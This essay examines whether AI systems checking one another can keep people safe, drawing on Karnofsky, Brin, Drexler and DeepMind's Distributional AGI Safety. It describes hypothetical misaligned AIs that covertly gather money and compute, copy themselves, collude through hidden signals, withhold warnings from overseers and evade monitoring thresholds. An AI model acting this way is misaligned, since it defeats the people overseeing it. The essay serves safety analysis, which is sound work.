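# AI systems checking one another as a safety mechanism, and the case that it fails against capable systems

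## What the proposal says and what it assumes

Peer checking is a proposal for keeping people safe from powerful artificial intelligence. Its supporters expect, or hope to arrange, a world with many AI systems of roughly equal strength, which would detect and stop any among them that became dangerous. The model is human society, where police, courts, rival firms and rival states restrain one another even though nobody has managed to make every person good. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls the idea "AI checks and balances". *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) calls the strategy of playing AGIs against each other "balance of power". An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system about as able as a person across most intellectual tasks.

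### Twenty systems

Suppose there are twenty AI systems, each with a different owner, such as a bank, a cloud-computing provider, a shipping line, a security company, a trading firm or a government. The systems are about equally capable, and each can write software, trade, sign contracts, hire people, and copy itself onto any computer it can pay for.

The trading firm's system has picked up an aim in training that its owner never intended, and it can pursue that aim better with more money and computing power. So it starts to acquire both, and does nothing in the first month that would alarm an accountant. It puts a little of each day's profit into accounts the firm doesn't know about, and it rents data-centre space through a chain of small companies to run extra copies of itself.

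The other nineteen systems are supposed to catch this. The bank's system detects an odd pattern of payments. The cloud provider's system detects a dozen tenants with unrelated names and identical workloads, and the security company's system detects something probing its customers' networks. They share their findings and warn their owners, then freeze the accounts, end the leases and close the security holes. Together the nineteen have far more money, hardware and skill than the trading system, so it loses or, better still, predicts that it would lose and never tries. Either way, nobody had to work out the trading system's goals beforehand.

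The trading system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It may be an excellent trader, and it need not be malicious or broken. In Karnofsky's account, this could happen because developers train AI by trial and error, rewarding whatever scores well. When the scorers are mistaken about something, they reward the wrong answer and may unintentionally train a system to mislead them.

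All twenty are also *capable systems*, meaning that they plan and act at or above the level of the best human experts, including in persuasion, hacking and strategy. Ordinary staff could probably cope with a much weaker misaligned system. The Cold Takes essay lists what an extremely advanced one might do: design its own successor, break into software around the world, make a fortune quickly, and avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect. Karnofsky adds that systems no better than people individually might achieve the same result through numbers, since they can copy themselves.

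A *multipolar world* has several powerful AI systems or owners, none of which can overrule the others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes one in which AGI arrives as a decentralised economy of specialised agents, a "state of affairs" rather than a single machine, and people mostly direct and verify the work. The economic argument for expecting this is that resources are scarce and knowledge is dispersed, so many specialists may serve people's needs more efficiently than one system that does everything.

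The opposite of a multipolar world is a *singleton*, a single agent or coalition with no effective rival. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world whose advanced agents had all come, without conquest, to hold fundamentally the same values. Twenty AI systems with twenty owners would therefore make up a singleton if they converged on one set of goals, so the number of systems does not determine whether the world is multipolar. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

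*Collusion* is cooperation between AI systems, open or tacit, against the interests of the people relying on them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Colluding agents do cooperate, but in a setting where people wanted them not to. They can do this without an explicit agreement. For example, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how pricing agents built on language models can settle on prices above the competitive level by themselves when a market has only a few sellers.

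Collusion between AIs can also be hard to see. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the technology non-profit Foresight Institute, describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues. They gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft, told it not to disclose the news, and said it could talk about the weather. When they asked about buying the shares, it answered that there were clouds on the horizon. The remark meant little to people, but a second AI recognized it as a warning and changed its investment advice.

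### Rivals in society and checkers in one organisation

In the twenty-system case, peer checking relies on rivalry among independent systems. The other nineteen systems work for their own owners, not as appointed guards, and each acts to protect its own interests or its owner's from the trading system.

A Foresight Institute chapter compares having AI systems check one another to the United States Constitution, whose drafters set institutions against one another instead of counting on good officials. It argues, roughly, that an agent with a small share of a large economy gets most of what it wants by trading with others, so it has an interest in upholding the rules that make trade possible and in restraining anyone who would break them. The chapter goes so far as to claim that people need not worry about AI systems' goals as long as those systems can get things only through voluntary cooperation.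 But each agent has to be small. The chapter concedes that if one grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger, the shared expectation of voluntary cooperation can collapse.

In the other form, one designer places the checkers inside one organisation. For example, a single company could run all twenty systems, with fifteen writing code and doing research and the other five trained to watch them. The five would criticise the fifteen's plans, audit their behaviour at random, and examine their internal workings for signs of an unintended aim. These checkers are assigned to watch the other systems, whereas the bank's system only had an interest in doing so.

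Karnofsky's example is computer security. An AI with an aim of its own that finds a security hole might keep quiet and save the hole to use later. A different AI, trained with rewards only for finding and patching holes, has less reason to hide one, because revealing it earns more reward than almost anything else the AI could do. The next step is to train several such AIs, each of which scores well only by finding holes the others missed. If they differ enough that none can confidently predict what another will report, keeping a hole secret becomes risky, because another AI may soon patch it.

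Proponents hope that people could then supervise work they don't fully understand. Karnofsky borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits an enormous company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't judge the candidates, but if they criticise one another, the child may only have to check some basic facts to see who is best. Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of proposals for safer AI rely on several systems in similar ways, although most safety research still studies one system at a time. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had a part in the idea's origin, later worked on how to use very capable systems in this way without letting them collude.

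An argument for one form may not apply to the other, though people often discuss them together. Inside a company, the designer picks the checkers, can retrain or delete them, and can cut the channels between them. In a multipolar world, nobody has that power over all twenty systems. Independent owners may use systems from different builders, whereas a company may well use copies of one model as both workers and checkers, since copies of software cost little to make. The company's five checkers watch only its other fifteen systems, so they do nothing about a dangerous system that somebody else is running.

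### Five assumptions

In both forms, it takes more than a large number of systems to get to the conclusion that people are safe. In terms of the twenty-system case, the argument assumes:

1. No system outmatches the rest. The trading system cannot beat the other nineteen, or as many of them as would actually oppose it.
2. The others notice in time. Enough of them recognise what it is doing while they can still stop it.
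3. They have reason to act. Something in their goals, their training or their owners' instructions makes stopping it worth the cost.
4. They do not join it. The trading system cannot win them over, and they don't drift into helping it.
5. Their action protects people. When the nineteen have finished, human beings are alive, unharmed and still in charge of their own affairs.

If all five assumptions hold, the misaligned system fails and people stay safe. If any one is false, that no longer follows, and how the case goes wrong depends on which one is false.

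Suppose the trading system uses its hidden data centres to work on its own design, and a few weeks later has a version of itself that is far better at hacking than any of the other nineteen. They see the threat, want to stop it, stay loyal and coordinate well, but it still shuts them out of their own servers. Bostrom raised this possibility in general terms, arguing that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep everyone else from catching up. The outcome depends on the system's strength relative to the whole coalition that opposes it. It may lose to all nineteen even if it is twice as strong as any one of them, but if only one opposes it, it may win without being stronger than its rivals.

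Or suppose the systems stay evenly matched, but nobody notices the trading system copying itself onto rented servers because each rental looks ordinary. The bank's system has access only to payments and the cloud provider's only to workloads. Their owners don't let them share information, either because the owners compete or because they have customers' privacy to protect. By the time the pattern is clear, the trading system has copies in forty countries. Karnofsky calls one version of this difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years while doping, because a system that behaves well and one that is good at appearing to can look the same from outside.

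The nineteen might also notice and do nothing. The shipping line's system has the evidence, but its job is moving containers. If it raises the alarm, it may lose a good customer or draw an attack on itself, and everyone would benefit from stopping the trading system whether or not the shipping line helped. Each of the nineteen can reason the same way and leave it to the other eighteen. Some supporters of peer checking expect most AI systems to be good, as most people are. Foresight Institute relies instead on each system's stake in the common rules, and in Karnofsky's version the developers supply the motive through training.

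A system that joins the trading system does more harm than one that stands aside. If all twenty systems are equally strong, the sides begin at nineteen against one. They become eighteen against one when a system stands aside, but eighteen against two when it changes sides. After nine have changed sides, it is ten against ten. The trading system can offer things such as a share of the computing power or a promise to leave an ally's projects alone, and a misaligned ally may find the offer better than anything its owner will ever give it. The systems don't need to communicate for the checking to fail. Karnofsky points out that even auditors might serve their own unintended aims best by leaving the most important problems out of their warnings to people. Five checkers in one company could each adopt that policy independently, and their reports would all look reassuring.

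The last assumption is easy to overlook because the story seems to end when the trading system loses. But suppose both sides attack power stations and banks during the fight, and the nineteen then divide the losing system's data centres among themselves. They have checked their peer to protect their own goals and their owners' property, but nothing in the first four assumptions requires them to keep a city's power on or give anything back.

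Fear of a takeover can do damage even if no takeover comes. Foresight Institute warns that an actor who believes a rival will soon be able to seize the world has reason to strike first, even if the belief is wrong. Several of the twenty owners might hold weapons. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* describes a similar risk among the human factions behind the machines, where a group that fears what another group will do with its AGI may try to capture an AGI first or build its own.

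The list does not include an assumption that every system is aligned, which is much of the proposal's appeal. Supporters of peer checking think the other systems can contain a few bad ones. *Formal Analysis* argues instead that a single AGI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the whole arrangement, so the condition for safety might have to hold for each system separately.

The proposal needs all five assumptions to hold at once. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about 59 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and an assumption can hold partly. One that holds for twelve systems out of nineteen may be enough, and a late warning may still prevent some harm. In a world with many systems, the assumptions would also have to hold again each time people build a new misaligned one.

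### Where the idea came from

The proposal is older than any of the systems it would now apply to. In *Engines of Creation*, a book mainly about molecular machines, Drexler wrote that institutions already control institutions and memes (ideas that spread from mind to mind) control memes, which suggests that "AI systems can control AI systems". Foresight Institute quotes the remark and dates it to 1988, but the book came out in 1986, and the roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed it for *Technology Review* that October (Moravec, 1986). Drexler's remark is an argument from analogy and doesn't specify which kind of control he meant, so it could be used to support either form of peer checking.

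The idea came back in December 2015 with the founding of OpenAI. In an interview, its co-chair Sam Altman said he expected that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander (2015) reprinted and disputed the interview within days in *Should AI Be Open?*.

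## The case that rival AI systems will restrain one another

Altman's expectation that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor helps explain why OpenAI was founded. Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, described a non-profit with a billion dollars of initial funding. Its founders wanted to put AI in many hands so that no single owner would control it. As quoted in Elektor Magazine, Altman reasoned that people are protected against "Dr. Evil" because most humans are good and can together contain the ones who aren't. He thought it far more likely that AIs would contain bad actors in the same way than that one AI would become a billion times more powerful than everything else.

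Altman states one of the five assumptions outright: no system will outmatch the rest. Two more depend on most AIs being good, so that they have a reason to act against a bad one and won't join it. He doesn't mention whether they would notice in time, or what the struggle would do to bystanders. It is also unclear why most AIs would be good. Elektor Magazine says that AI which develops as part of humanity will be about as good and as bad as people are now. But that is a prediction about how training turns out. Much of the appeal of peer checking was that people wouldn't have to get training right, and in Altman's version they still have to get it right most of the time.

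Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has similarly argued that if somebody builds a bad AI, good AIs will go after it as police go after criminals. He also holds that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, so he expects dangerous systems to be rare and mostly the work of dangerous people. That would leave good AIs with fewer systems to stop, but the assumption excludes many of the cases that worry his critics, in which a system develops a bad aim that nobody gave it.

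Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, based his argument on computing power rather than goodness. His July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, defended Meta's policy of publishing its models for anyone to download and run. He argued that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to restrain bad actors with less. He pointed to Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch abuse by people running smaller systems.

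I̶n̶ that example Meta owns the ground, though.

It can see all the traffic and delete any account, and nobody has that power over the world at large. The letter also drops the idea that the rivals are equals. Stronger actors check weaker ones, and Zuckerberg doesn't say who checks the strongest. If the trading firm in the twenty-system case owned the most hardware, his rule would have the misaligned system checking the others. To guard against unintended harm from AI, he relied on outsiders examining the published models rather than on AIs stopping one another.

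### Brin's plan for accountable AIs

Altman, LeCun and Zuckerberg mostly expect AI systems to check one another on their own. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction novelist, thinks people will have to arrange it, and he has worked out in some detail how they might.

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin recalls that priests and moralists preached good conduct for thousands of years without much effect on the worst predators. He expects ethical rules built into machines to do no better, because a clever enough machine will interpret them to suit itself, as a lawyer would. Societies succeeded, in his view, by letting people who stood to suffer from abuses watch and challenge the powerful. He calls this reciprocal accountability and finds it in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. In science, researchers miss many of their own errors, but their rivals are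 delighted to find them. He therefore proposes countering dangerous AI with more AIs, as long as they are independent, roughly equal, and rewarded for holding one another to account.

*Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023), a companion to Brin's *WIRED* essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, sets out what it would take for AIs to restrain one another. The most powerful AIs must become separate individuals. Systems that one corporation controls completely can't be rivals to each other, and a system that spreads everywhere without a boundary can't be a rival either. The AIs also need rewards for exposing one another's faults, in the form of memory, processor time or access to things in the physical world. Finally, when an AI has grown larger while behaving well, people should let it reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs that can go on competing fairly. This reward would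 also limit the AI's size, and Brin admits that it could be tricky.

In Jacobs' *If When podcast interview with David Brin transcript* (2023), Brin argues that AIs need individuality to restrain one another. A program can look for flaws in another without any sense of self, but he says that without self-interest it has no motive to become anyone's champion. His analogy is a person who faces a predatory lawyer and hires another, which works because the second lawyer wants to win. Brin imagines an AI that uncovers a plot against humanity, receives a quadrillion computations on a supercomputer as its reward, and uses them to look for more plots. He gives AIs the job of detecting plots because he thinks no human is fast enough to do it.

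Brin wants AIs to carry identification so that rewards and reputations can attach to identifiable individuals. On the podcast Mindplex in 2024, he proposed that every AI above a certain level should register and keep its identity in a slot of memory on a particular physical machine, though the rest of it could run anywhere. Banks, governments and private individuals would check an AI's identity and reputation before doing business with it. AIs without identification would earn less and get fewer resources if enough people and institutions refused to deal with them. By March 2026, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin wanted a mandatory digital licence for every agent, along with "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones.

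In the twenty-system case, the cloud provider would turn away an unlicensed AI that tried to rent servers, and the system that exposed the trading system's scheme would collect the bounty. But the trading system rents through small companies, and a provider that checks AIs' licences may never learn that an AI is behind an ordinary-looking corporate lease. Licensing would therefore also need rules on who owns and runs companies. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined Brin on Mindplex, thought existing financial rules on identifying customers could be a start. He saw no technical obstacle, but he did see political ones, because American businesses already refuse identification from some countries.

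Brin and Goertzel disagreed about whether an AI's identity should be tied to a physical machine. Brin wanted it to be, so that people could locate the chip of an AI that went rogue. Goertzel preferred a purely cryptographic identity because an army or intelligence agency that can find the chip can also take it over. Withdrawing an identity carries a similar risk, since whoever can withdraw it from a dangerous AI can also withdraw it from a harmless competitor. Brin's plan doesn't settle who should hold that power.

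In *AIlien Minds*, Brin (2026) doesn't think isolation is a good substitute for rivalry among AIs. Discussing a version of Google's Gemini that runs on a single disconnected server, he warns that confinement gives AIs an incentive to escape, and that if even a few do, they will be the ancestors of those that follow. This argument assumes that escaped systems can survive and multiply, but if they can, confining most AIs isn't enough.

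Of the defenders discussed here, Brin comes closest to addressing all five assumptions. He asks for rough equality among AIs, relies on them to notice misbehavior, rewards them for acting on it, and hopes that a sense of self will keep them from merging. He suggests that people may be protected because rival AIs may want human allies. People would be slow and dull by comparison, but their resources might decide a contest between two evenly matched AIs, and when one AI tried to fool them, another could warn them. Brin concedes in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* that this "sounds iffy". On Mindplex he added that people should keep control of electricity and chips for another twenty or thirty years, as bargaining power. Goertzel replied that there is no unified "us" to bargain, since different groups of people are currently trying to kill each other.

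### Madison's precedent

*Gaming the Future*, the Foresight Institute book that contains the AI chapter discussed earlier, draws on constitutional design to reach a similar position. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, wrote in 1788 that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Foresight Institute sees him as facing an alignment problem. Large institutions were the superintelligences of his time. Judging by history, they were likely to oppress people, and he couldn't count on giving them good values.

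Besides setting institutions against one another, the drafters gave each official only the power needed for the job. This made government slower, which Foresight Institute considers a benefit. The drafters were trying to avoid tyranny, which is easier than building the best possible government. By analogy, instead of designing a permanent settlement among AIs, people need only prevent the worst outcomes and keep power divided until later minds, human or artificial, can improve on the arrangement.

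For AI, this means keeping each system's powers narrow, so that one with bad aims can't do much to pursue them. Systems that control physical machinery need other systems in place to counter them. The book's argument about trade also requires computer security that holds however intelligent the attacker is, because an AI has much less reason to defend property rights if it can break in and take computing power instead of buying it. The book counts on AIs having a stake in common rules, but nobody has yet built the security this requires across the whole economy.

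The book is less reassuring about whether the systems would join forces. AIs might be able to inspect one another's source code and prove how they will behave, which people can't do, and Foresight Institute warns that they could use this to cooperate better than humans can. Its hope for people is comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising and trading with others. This gives AIs a reason to trade with people, but it doesn't determine how much people would receive or stop an AI from preferring to take what they have.

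### More than one attempt

Supporters of a world with many AIs also make an argument that doesn't depend on any AI policing another. If the first AGI will rule everything, its developers have one attempt at aligning it, and humanity has rarely solved a hard problem the first time without feedback. If many AGIs arrive over several years and none takes over, the first can have serious flaws, because developers can study it and do better with the next.

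The history of language models gives this some support. Almost nobody in 2015 foresaw systems like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If someone had asked the alignment researchers of 2015 to make GPT-4 safe without seeing it or its predecessors, they would hardly have known where to begin. A few years of trial and error with weaker models produced methods that worked reasonably well. However, those models couldn't do much harm when they made mistakes, so the comparison holds only if early capable systems leave people able to correct them.

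Racing also matters less in such a world. A company that is six months behind loses customers but not all influence over the future, so it can accept some delay to work on safety. A few misaligned AIs needn't cause a catastrophe either. Human societies mostly stay peaceful despite criminals and people without a conscience, because everyone else can contain them. For AI, this depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning the resources a defender needs to cancel a given amount of resources used in an attack. A large well-behaved majority should be able to contain a rogue minority if defence takes no more resources than attack, but the majority doesn't help much if a single attacker can do enormous damage with few resources.

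A coalition of rivals might stop the leading AI from growing until it can beat everyone. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a larger empire has more cities and more science, so it grows faster, and a good player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps winning. Human opponents can see this coming, so they often form a coalition against the leader, who might beat any of them alone but can't beat them together. Several AIs could do the same, unless one improves so quickly that it wins before the coalition forms.

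This is probably the best argument that no system will outmatch the rest. It also explains the AIs' motive, since each joins the coalition to save itself. But the early coalitions in these games tend to settle into two almost equally strong blocs that stay at war with each other. The players also protect their own positions, and will give up a city if that improves their chances. AIs that did the same would endanger the people living there. Competition might even make the AIs' goals diverge from people's over time.

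### How far the human analogy goes

These arguments all borrow from human history, and relations among states are an obvious place to test them because no world government keeps the peace. Modern Europe is the usual example of a lasting balance of power. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth and colleagues (2007) used eight case studies of other international systems, covering more than two thousand years, to examine whether states had kept any one power from dominating.

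Rival states have often failed to restrain a rising power. Some international systems stayed balanced for long periods, but others fell under a single power, as the Chinese states fell to Qin and much of the Mediterranean fell to Rome. Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight cases and concluded that the record was inconsistent with any theory on which international systems tend toward balance. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable frequency, and states aren't AIs. Still, the finding undercuts the assumption that rivals will combine against a rising power just because it would be in their joint interest.

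Human conquerors had to govern what they had taken through officials who could be lazy, corrupt or disloyal. An AI might avoid much of that trouble by staffing a captured data centre with copies of itself, which would start out with its goals. If so, one of the limits on human empires would be weaker for AIs, and the historical record might make a balance of power among them look easier than it would be.

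Copying is also a problem for Brin's plan. People can't copy themselves, however rich they are, and their children take years to grow up and may disagree with them. Brin accepts on Mindplex that "you can't give the vote to something that can make infinite copies of itself", and he wants to encourage the most powerful AIs to remain few in number. Goertzel points out that a rich AI could get around this by building a factory that makes physically separate robots with the same initial views. Because they would start with the same views, nineteen of these robots might provide no more of a check than one.

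Goertzel noted that ten thousand AIs could fuse into a single mind, which ten thousand people can't do, so mutual accountability lasts only if most of the AIs want to stay separate. Brin agreed that this was the central issue. Addressing any future AI that might be listening, he replied that a single dominant mind goes wrong because nobody is left to criticise its delusions. He thinks nature and history are full of monoliths that failed for this reason. Goertzel answered that this may be true only of evolved creatures, and that an engineered mind might have some other way to correct its delusions.

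Legal scholars have begun to work on what counts as one AI. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, treat it as a question of liability, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that societies could confer personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. Courts would then have an "individual" to sanction behind a contract with an AI, which would help with Brin's registry. But a legal identity is useful only if the penalty attached to it deters the AI, and losing the registered copy may not deter an AI that has unregistered copies elsewhere.

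Reputation works among people partly because they are bad at pretending. Foresight Institute observes that emotions such as shame discourage people from breaking rules and also reveal some of their motives, and that much of civilisation's stability depends on this. An AI may not reveal its motives in this way. A registry could record years of perfect conduct by a system that was waiting for a better opportunity to break the rules, and other AIs consulting the registry would see an excellent reputation.

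An older dispute concerns whether AIs would care about society at all. When Brin imagined "mega minds" politely holding one another to account, the writer Michael Anissimov objected that he was treating them as human. Anissimov argued that the desire to belong to a group took evolution millions of years to produce, and that no AI will have it unless someone deliberately builds it in. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* replied that belonging to civilisation has such large advantages that AIs would have no other rational choice, whether or not they were grateful to be included. This is a fair answer for an AI that needs what others make, but the advantages might be too small to matter to one that could take those things or make them alone.

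Madison's checks had similar human support. He called dependence on the people the "primary control" on government and described the separation of powers as an extra precaution. Presidents and legislators needed citizens to vote, pay taxes and serve in the army. AIs checking one another might need none of this from people. Their checks would then lack the primary control that the separation of powers was meant to supplement. Brin's wish to keep electricity and chips in human hands is an attempt to restore that control.

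### Why defenders accept an imperfect check

The defenders expect most of these objections. Asked whether some powerful AI will try to cheat and take over, Brin answers "Of course", because he considers cheating a law of nature. He also concedes that accountability among people works less well than it should, but argues that it has worked far better than every other method people have tried. Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, calls reciprocal competition "the only method that ever tamed human predators". Anyone who would rather rely on a single trusted system has to explain who would notice if it went wrong, and what they could do about it.

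The reply is a strong argument against trusting one unchecked AI. If that AI is misaligned, there is no second chance, whereas several flawed AIs checking one another may expose some of the flaws. The reply is weaker against waiting to build such systems until people understand them better. Brin rejects waiting because he thinks a moratorium can't work, but that is a political judgement and could change. The reply also depends on the balance between rivals lasting. If one AI wins or the rivals merge, people end up with a single system anyway, and probably not one they would have chosen to trust.

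Goertzel defends a more limited claim about early AGIs, which he expects to belong to particular groups of people, each with its own money, culture and interests. He thinks it is "incredibly important" at that stage to have many different systems holding one another to account, because without them the world would probably slide quickly into some form of domination. He is much less sure that a society of separate, competing individuals will still make sense once there are superintelligences.

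## The case that collusion can be designed out

When one organisation runs all the AI systems, its designers decide which of them communicate, what each one knows and how long it retains information. Eric Drexler argues that this control is enough to keep even very capable systems from colluding. Goertzel's worry that thousands of AIs might fuse applies to AIs that choose which others to interact with.

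In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 restatement, Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish the idea. Drexler published a full version in section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), whose broader thesis is that very capable AI will arrive as many services with bounded tasks rather than as a single agent. The section is about "oracles", systems that only answer questions, and its title states its conclusion, "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided".

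### Trust from untrusted parts

People would like to ask superintelligent systems how to make AI safe, but a system with a hidden aim might lie. Other systems could check its answers, but the usual objection is that they would collude with it.

Drexler grants much of this. He treats every component as an actor that may have reasons to join the others in deceiving people. He assumes only that developers can build systems able to answer such questions and can control what information reaches each system during training and use. He then looks for arrangements in which joint deception fails. If one exists, people can rely on its output without relying on any single component.

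The objection holds that checks among such systems must fail, so one workable arrangement is enough to refute it, even if other arrangements would lead to collusion. Drexler also thinks his opponents haven't made their case. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in 2015 that the argument for robust collusion makes "a lot of implicit assumptions".

But "readily" implies both that a safe arrangement exists and that the companies building AI would find it easy to adopt. Whether the second is true depends on what those companies want.

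### Six conditions

The 2019 report lists five circumstances that help collusion and five opposite ones that disrupt it. The 2025 version has a sixth pair, on communication.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems | Many systems |
| Defectors | Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
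| Communication | Any two systems can talk | Few, limited channels |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, mostly hidden actions |
| Shared knowledge | All the systems know these circumstances | Systems lack facts that matter for strategy |

Adding critics works best against collusion when a single report can stop a plan. Suppose each critic independently has a 30 percent chance of reporting a fault that conspirators want hidden, and one report is enough. The fault stays hidden with probability 0.7 to the power of the number of critics, which is 34 percent for three critics and under 3 percent for ten. If stopping the plan instead took reports from six of the ten critics, the conspiracy would succeed about 95 percent of the time.

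Adding AI systems makes collusion harder only if the collusion needs all of them. If it needs only some, each added system is another potential recruit. Dictators keep their inner circles small for this reason, since a coup needs only some of the courtiers. Drexler wrote in 2019 that the potential for collusion decreases as the number of systems grows, but in 2025 he wrote only that larger numbers "can" make it harder.

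Letting any one critic stop a plan also means that some sound plans will be held up. If ten critics each wrongly object to 5 percent of sound plans, and their errors are independent, together they will hold up about 40 percent of sound plans.

The calculation also assumed that the systems decide independently. Ten copies that always decide alike give the same protection as one, and the fault stays hidden 70 percent of the time. This is why Drexler wants systems with different histories. He also wants them to have opposed objectives, so that a proposer gains when people adopt its plan, while a critic gains by finding flaws in the plan and forgoes that gain if it stays silent.

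Limiting communication between AI systems makes it hard for them to agree on a lie or offer a bribe. They can still arrive at the same policy independently, as pricing agents do when they settle on high prices without an agreement.

Repetition matters because it lets colluding systems reward each other later. Say a critic gets 5 points for exposing a proposer, 3 points per round for as long as the two protect each other, and 1 point per round after the arrangement collapses. If it values each future round at a fraction *d* of the one before, silence is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and exposure is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Silence is at least as good as exposure only when *d*, the critic's patience, is at least one half. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a model of this kind for two sellers who set prices indefinitely, with one parameter for each seller's patience and another for how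 precisely it can monitor the market. Drexler's single decision corresponds to a patience of zero, where exposure is always better. However, wiping a system's memory reduces its patience to zero only if it doesn't care what happens after its own task ends. A system with a long-term goal might stay silent even if it expects nothing in return.

Shared knowledge is the least intuitive condition for collusion. A system willing to conspire still takes a risk if it can't tell who else is involved, what they know, or whether the whole job is a test. Drexler considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems, though almost isolated, deduce that others like themselves exist and reason their way to a common plot. He replies that such systems would also deduce that they face specialised critics and judges unlike themselves, and would conclude that deception is risky or hopeless. His reply works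 if those critics really are different and report faults, but it can't establish that they will report them.

Drexler argues that good engineering leads to the conditions that disrupt collusion anyway. Developers want several competing proposals and varied critics because this improves the answers. They limit connections between components to avoid unwanted dependencies, reuse a fixed model because its results are stable, and give each system the information its task requires.

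### A plan for a power grid

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes an "agency architecture" that divides large tasks into four roles: proposing plans, choosing one, executing it and overseeing the work. AI systems compete to do most of this, but people choose the plan, with AI advisers pointing out problems.

Suppose a grid operator asks four models from different builders for a plan to keep the power on through winter storms. One of the models has a hidden aim. Its plan is the best of the four, except that new controllers in sixty substations will accept any software update signed with a single key, so whoever holds that key could open every breaker at once.

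Suppose eight AI critics review plans for a power grid, and one plan would let anyone who stole a single key black out the region. Each critic starts with no memory of earlier jobs, sees the grid data and the plans without the proposers' names, and reports only to the operator's engineers. It earns a reward for every fault the engineers confirm. To keep the flaw hidden, all eight critics would have to leave it out of their reports, but the proposer can't ask them to, can't reward them and won't deal with them again. Seven leave it out anyway, some because they missed it and some because they have hidden aims of their own, but the engineers still learn of it from the eighth.

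The collusion fails here because the engineers can test the eighth critic's claim without deciding whether it is more honest than the other seven. They set up two of the controllers on a bench and sign a false update, and the breakers open.

Even if all eight had missed it, the proposer would still need help later. One executor installs controllers and never handles keys, while another issues the keys under a standing rule that every substation gets its own. Auditors who haven't seen the critics' reports then compare the finished work with the safety standards. At least one executor would have to break the rule, and every auditor would have to overlook the violation.

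The example depends on a fault that engineers can easily test for. If the critic had warned of an instability that no human could understand, the engineers would have had seven reassuring reports and one alarming one, with no way to tell which to believe. The plan's wording could also contain a request for silence that only another AI would recognise, much as the remark about clouds on the horizon passed on a warning about Microsoft's shares. The operator could have another model rewrite each plan in a standard form, but that model might also be colluding.

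Drexler accepts that reckless or malicious people may build something dangerous outside any such arrangement, so he thinks alignment alone wouldn't ensure safety. He wants AI agencies to help build defences in advance, using war games in closed simulators where some systems devise attacks and others look for early moves to stop them. Whether these defences would be enough depends on the offence-defence balance.

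### Rules for an economy of agents

Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) applies similar thinking to an economy in which agents from many owners trade with one another. It proposes four layers of defence, on the theory that any one may fail but they will seldom fail together.

The main layer is market design. Agents trade inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment with monitored gates to the internet, the banks and physical infrastructure. Firewalls within the sandbox stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that holds data. Every agent has a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner and, before taking on high-stakes work, posts a bond that it loses if an independent AI overseer finds it acted maliciously or negligently. Software searches the transaction records for signs of collusion, such as money moving in a loop among supposedly unconnected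 agents, and circuit breakers slow or halt trading when one group starts to monopolise resources.

An agent must meet baseline safety requirements before it can join the system. It must resist manipulation, authorised overseers must be able to shut it down, and it must be aligned as an individual. Meeting these requirements takes some of the work that peer checking was supposed to save. Overseers then monitor for problems the rules didn't anticipate, including clusters of agents that work together so closely that they are becoming one very capable system. They keep the thresholds that trigger a response secret and vary them, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Regulation adds legal liability, insurance and limits on how much computing power any agent or owner can accumulate.

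The firewalls and secret triggers fit Drexler's conditions well, but the identities and reputations fit them badly. Although identities and reputations let people hold an agent responsible, they also let agents recognise old partners, see what those partners did and return favours, which is how repeated interaction helps collusion. Brin's registry has the same drawback. *Distributional AGI Safety* even counts it as an advantage that digital agents may be copies of one model and can exchange information very fast, though Drexler would say both properties aid collusion.

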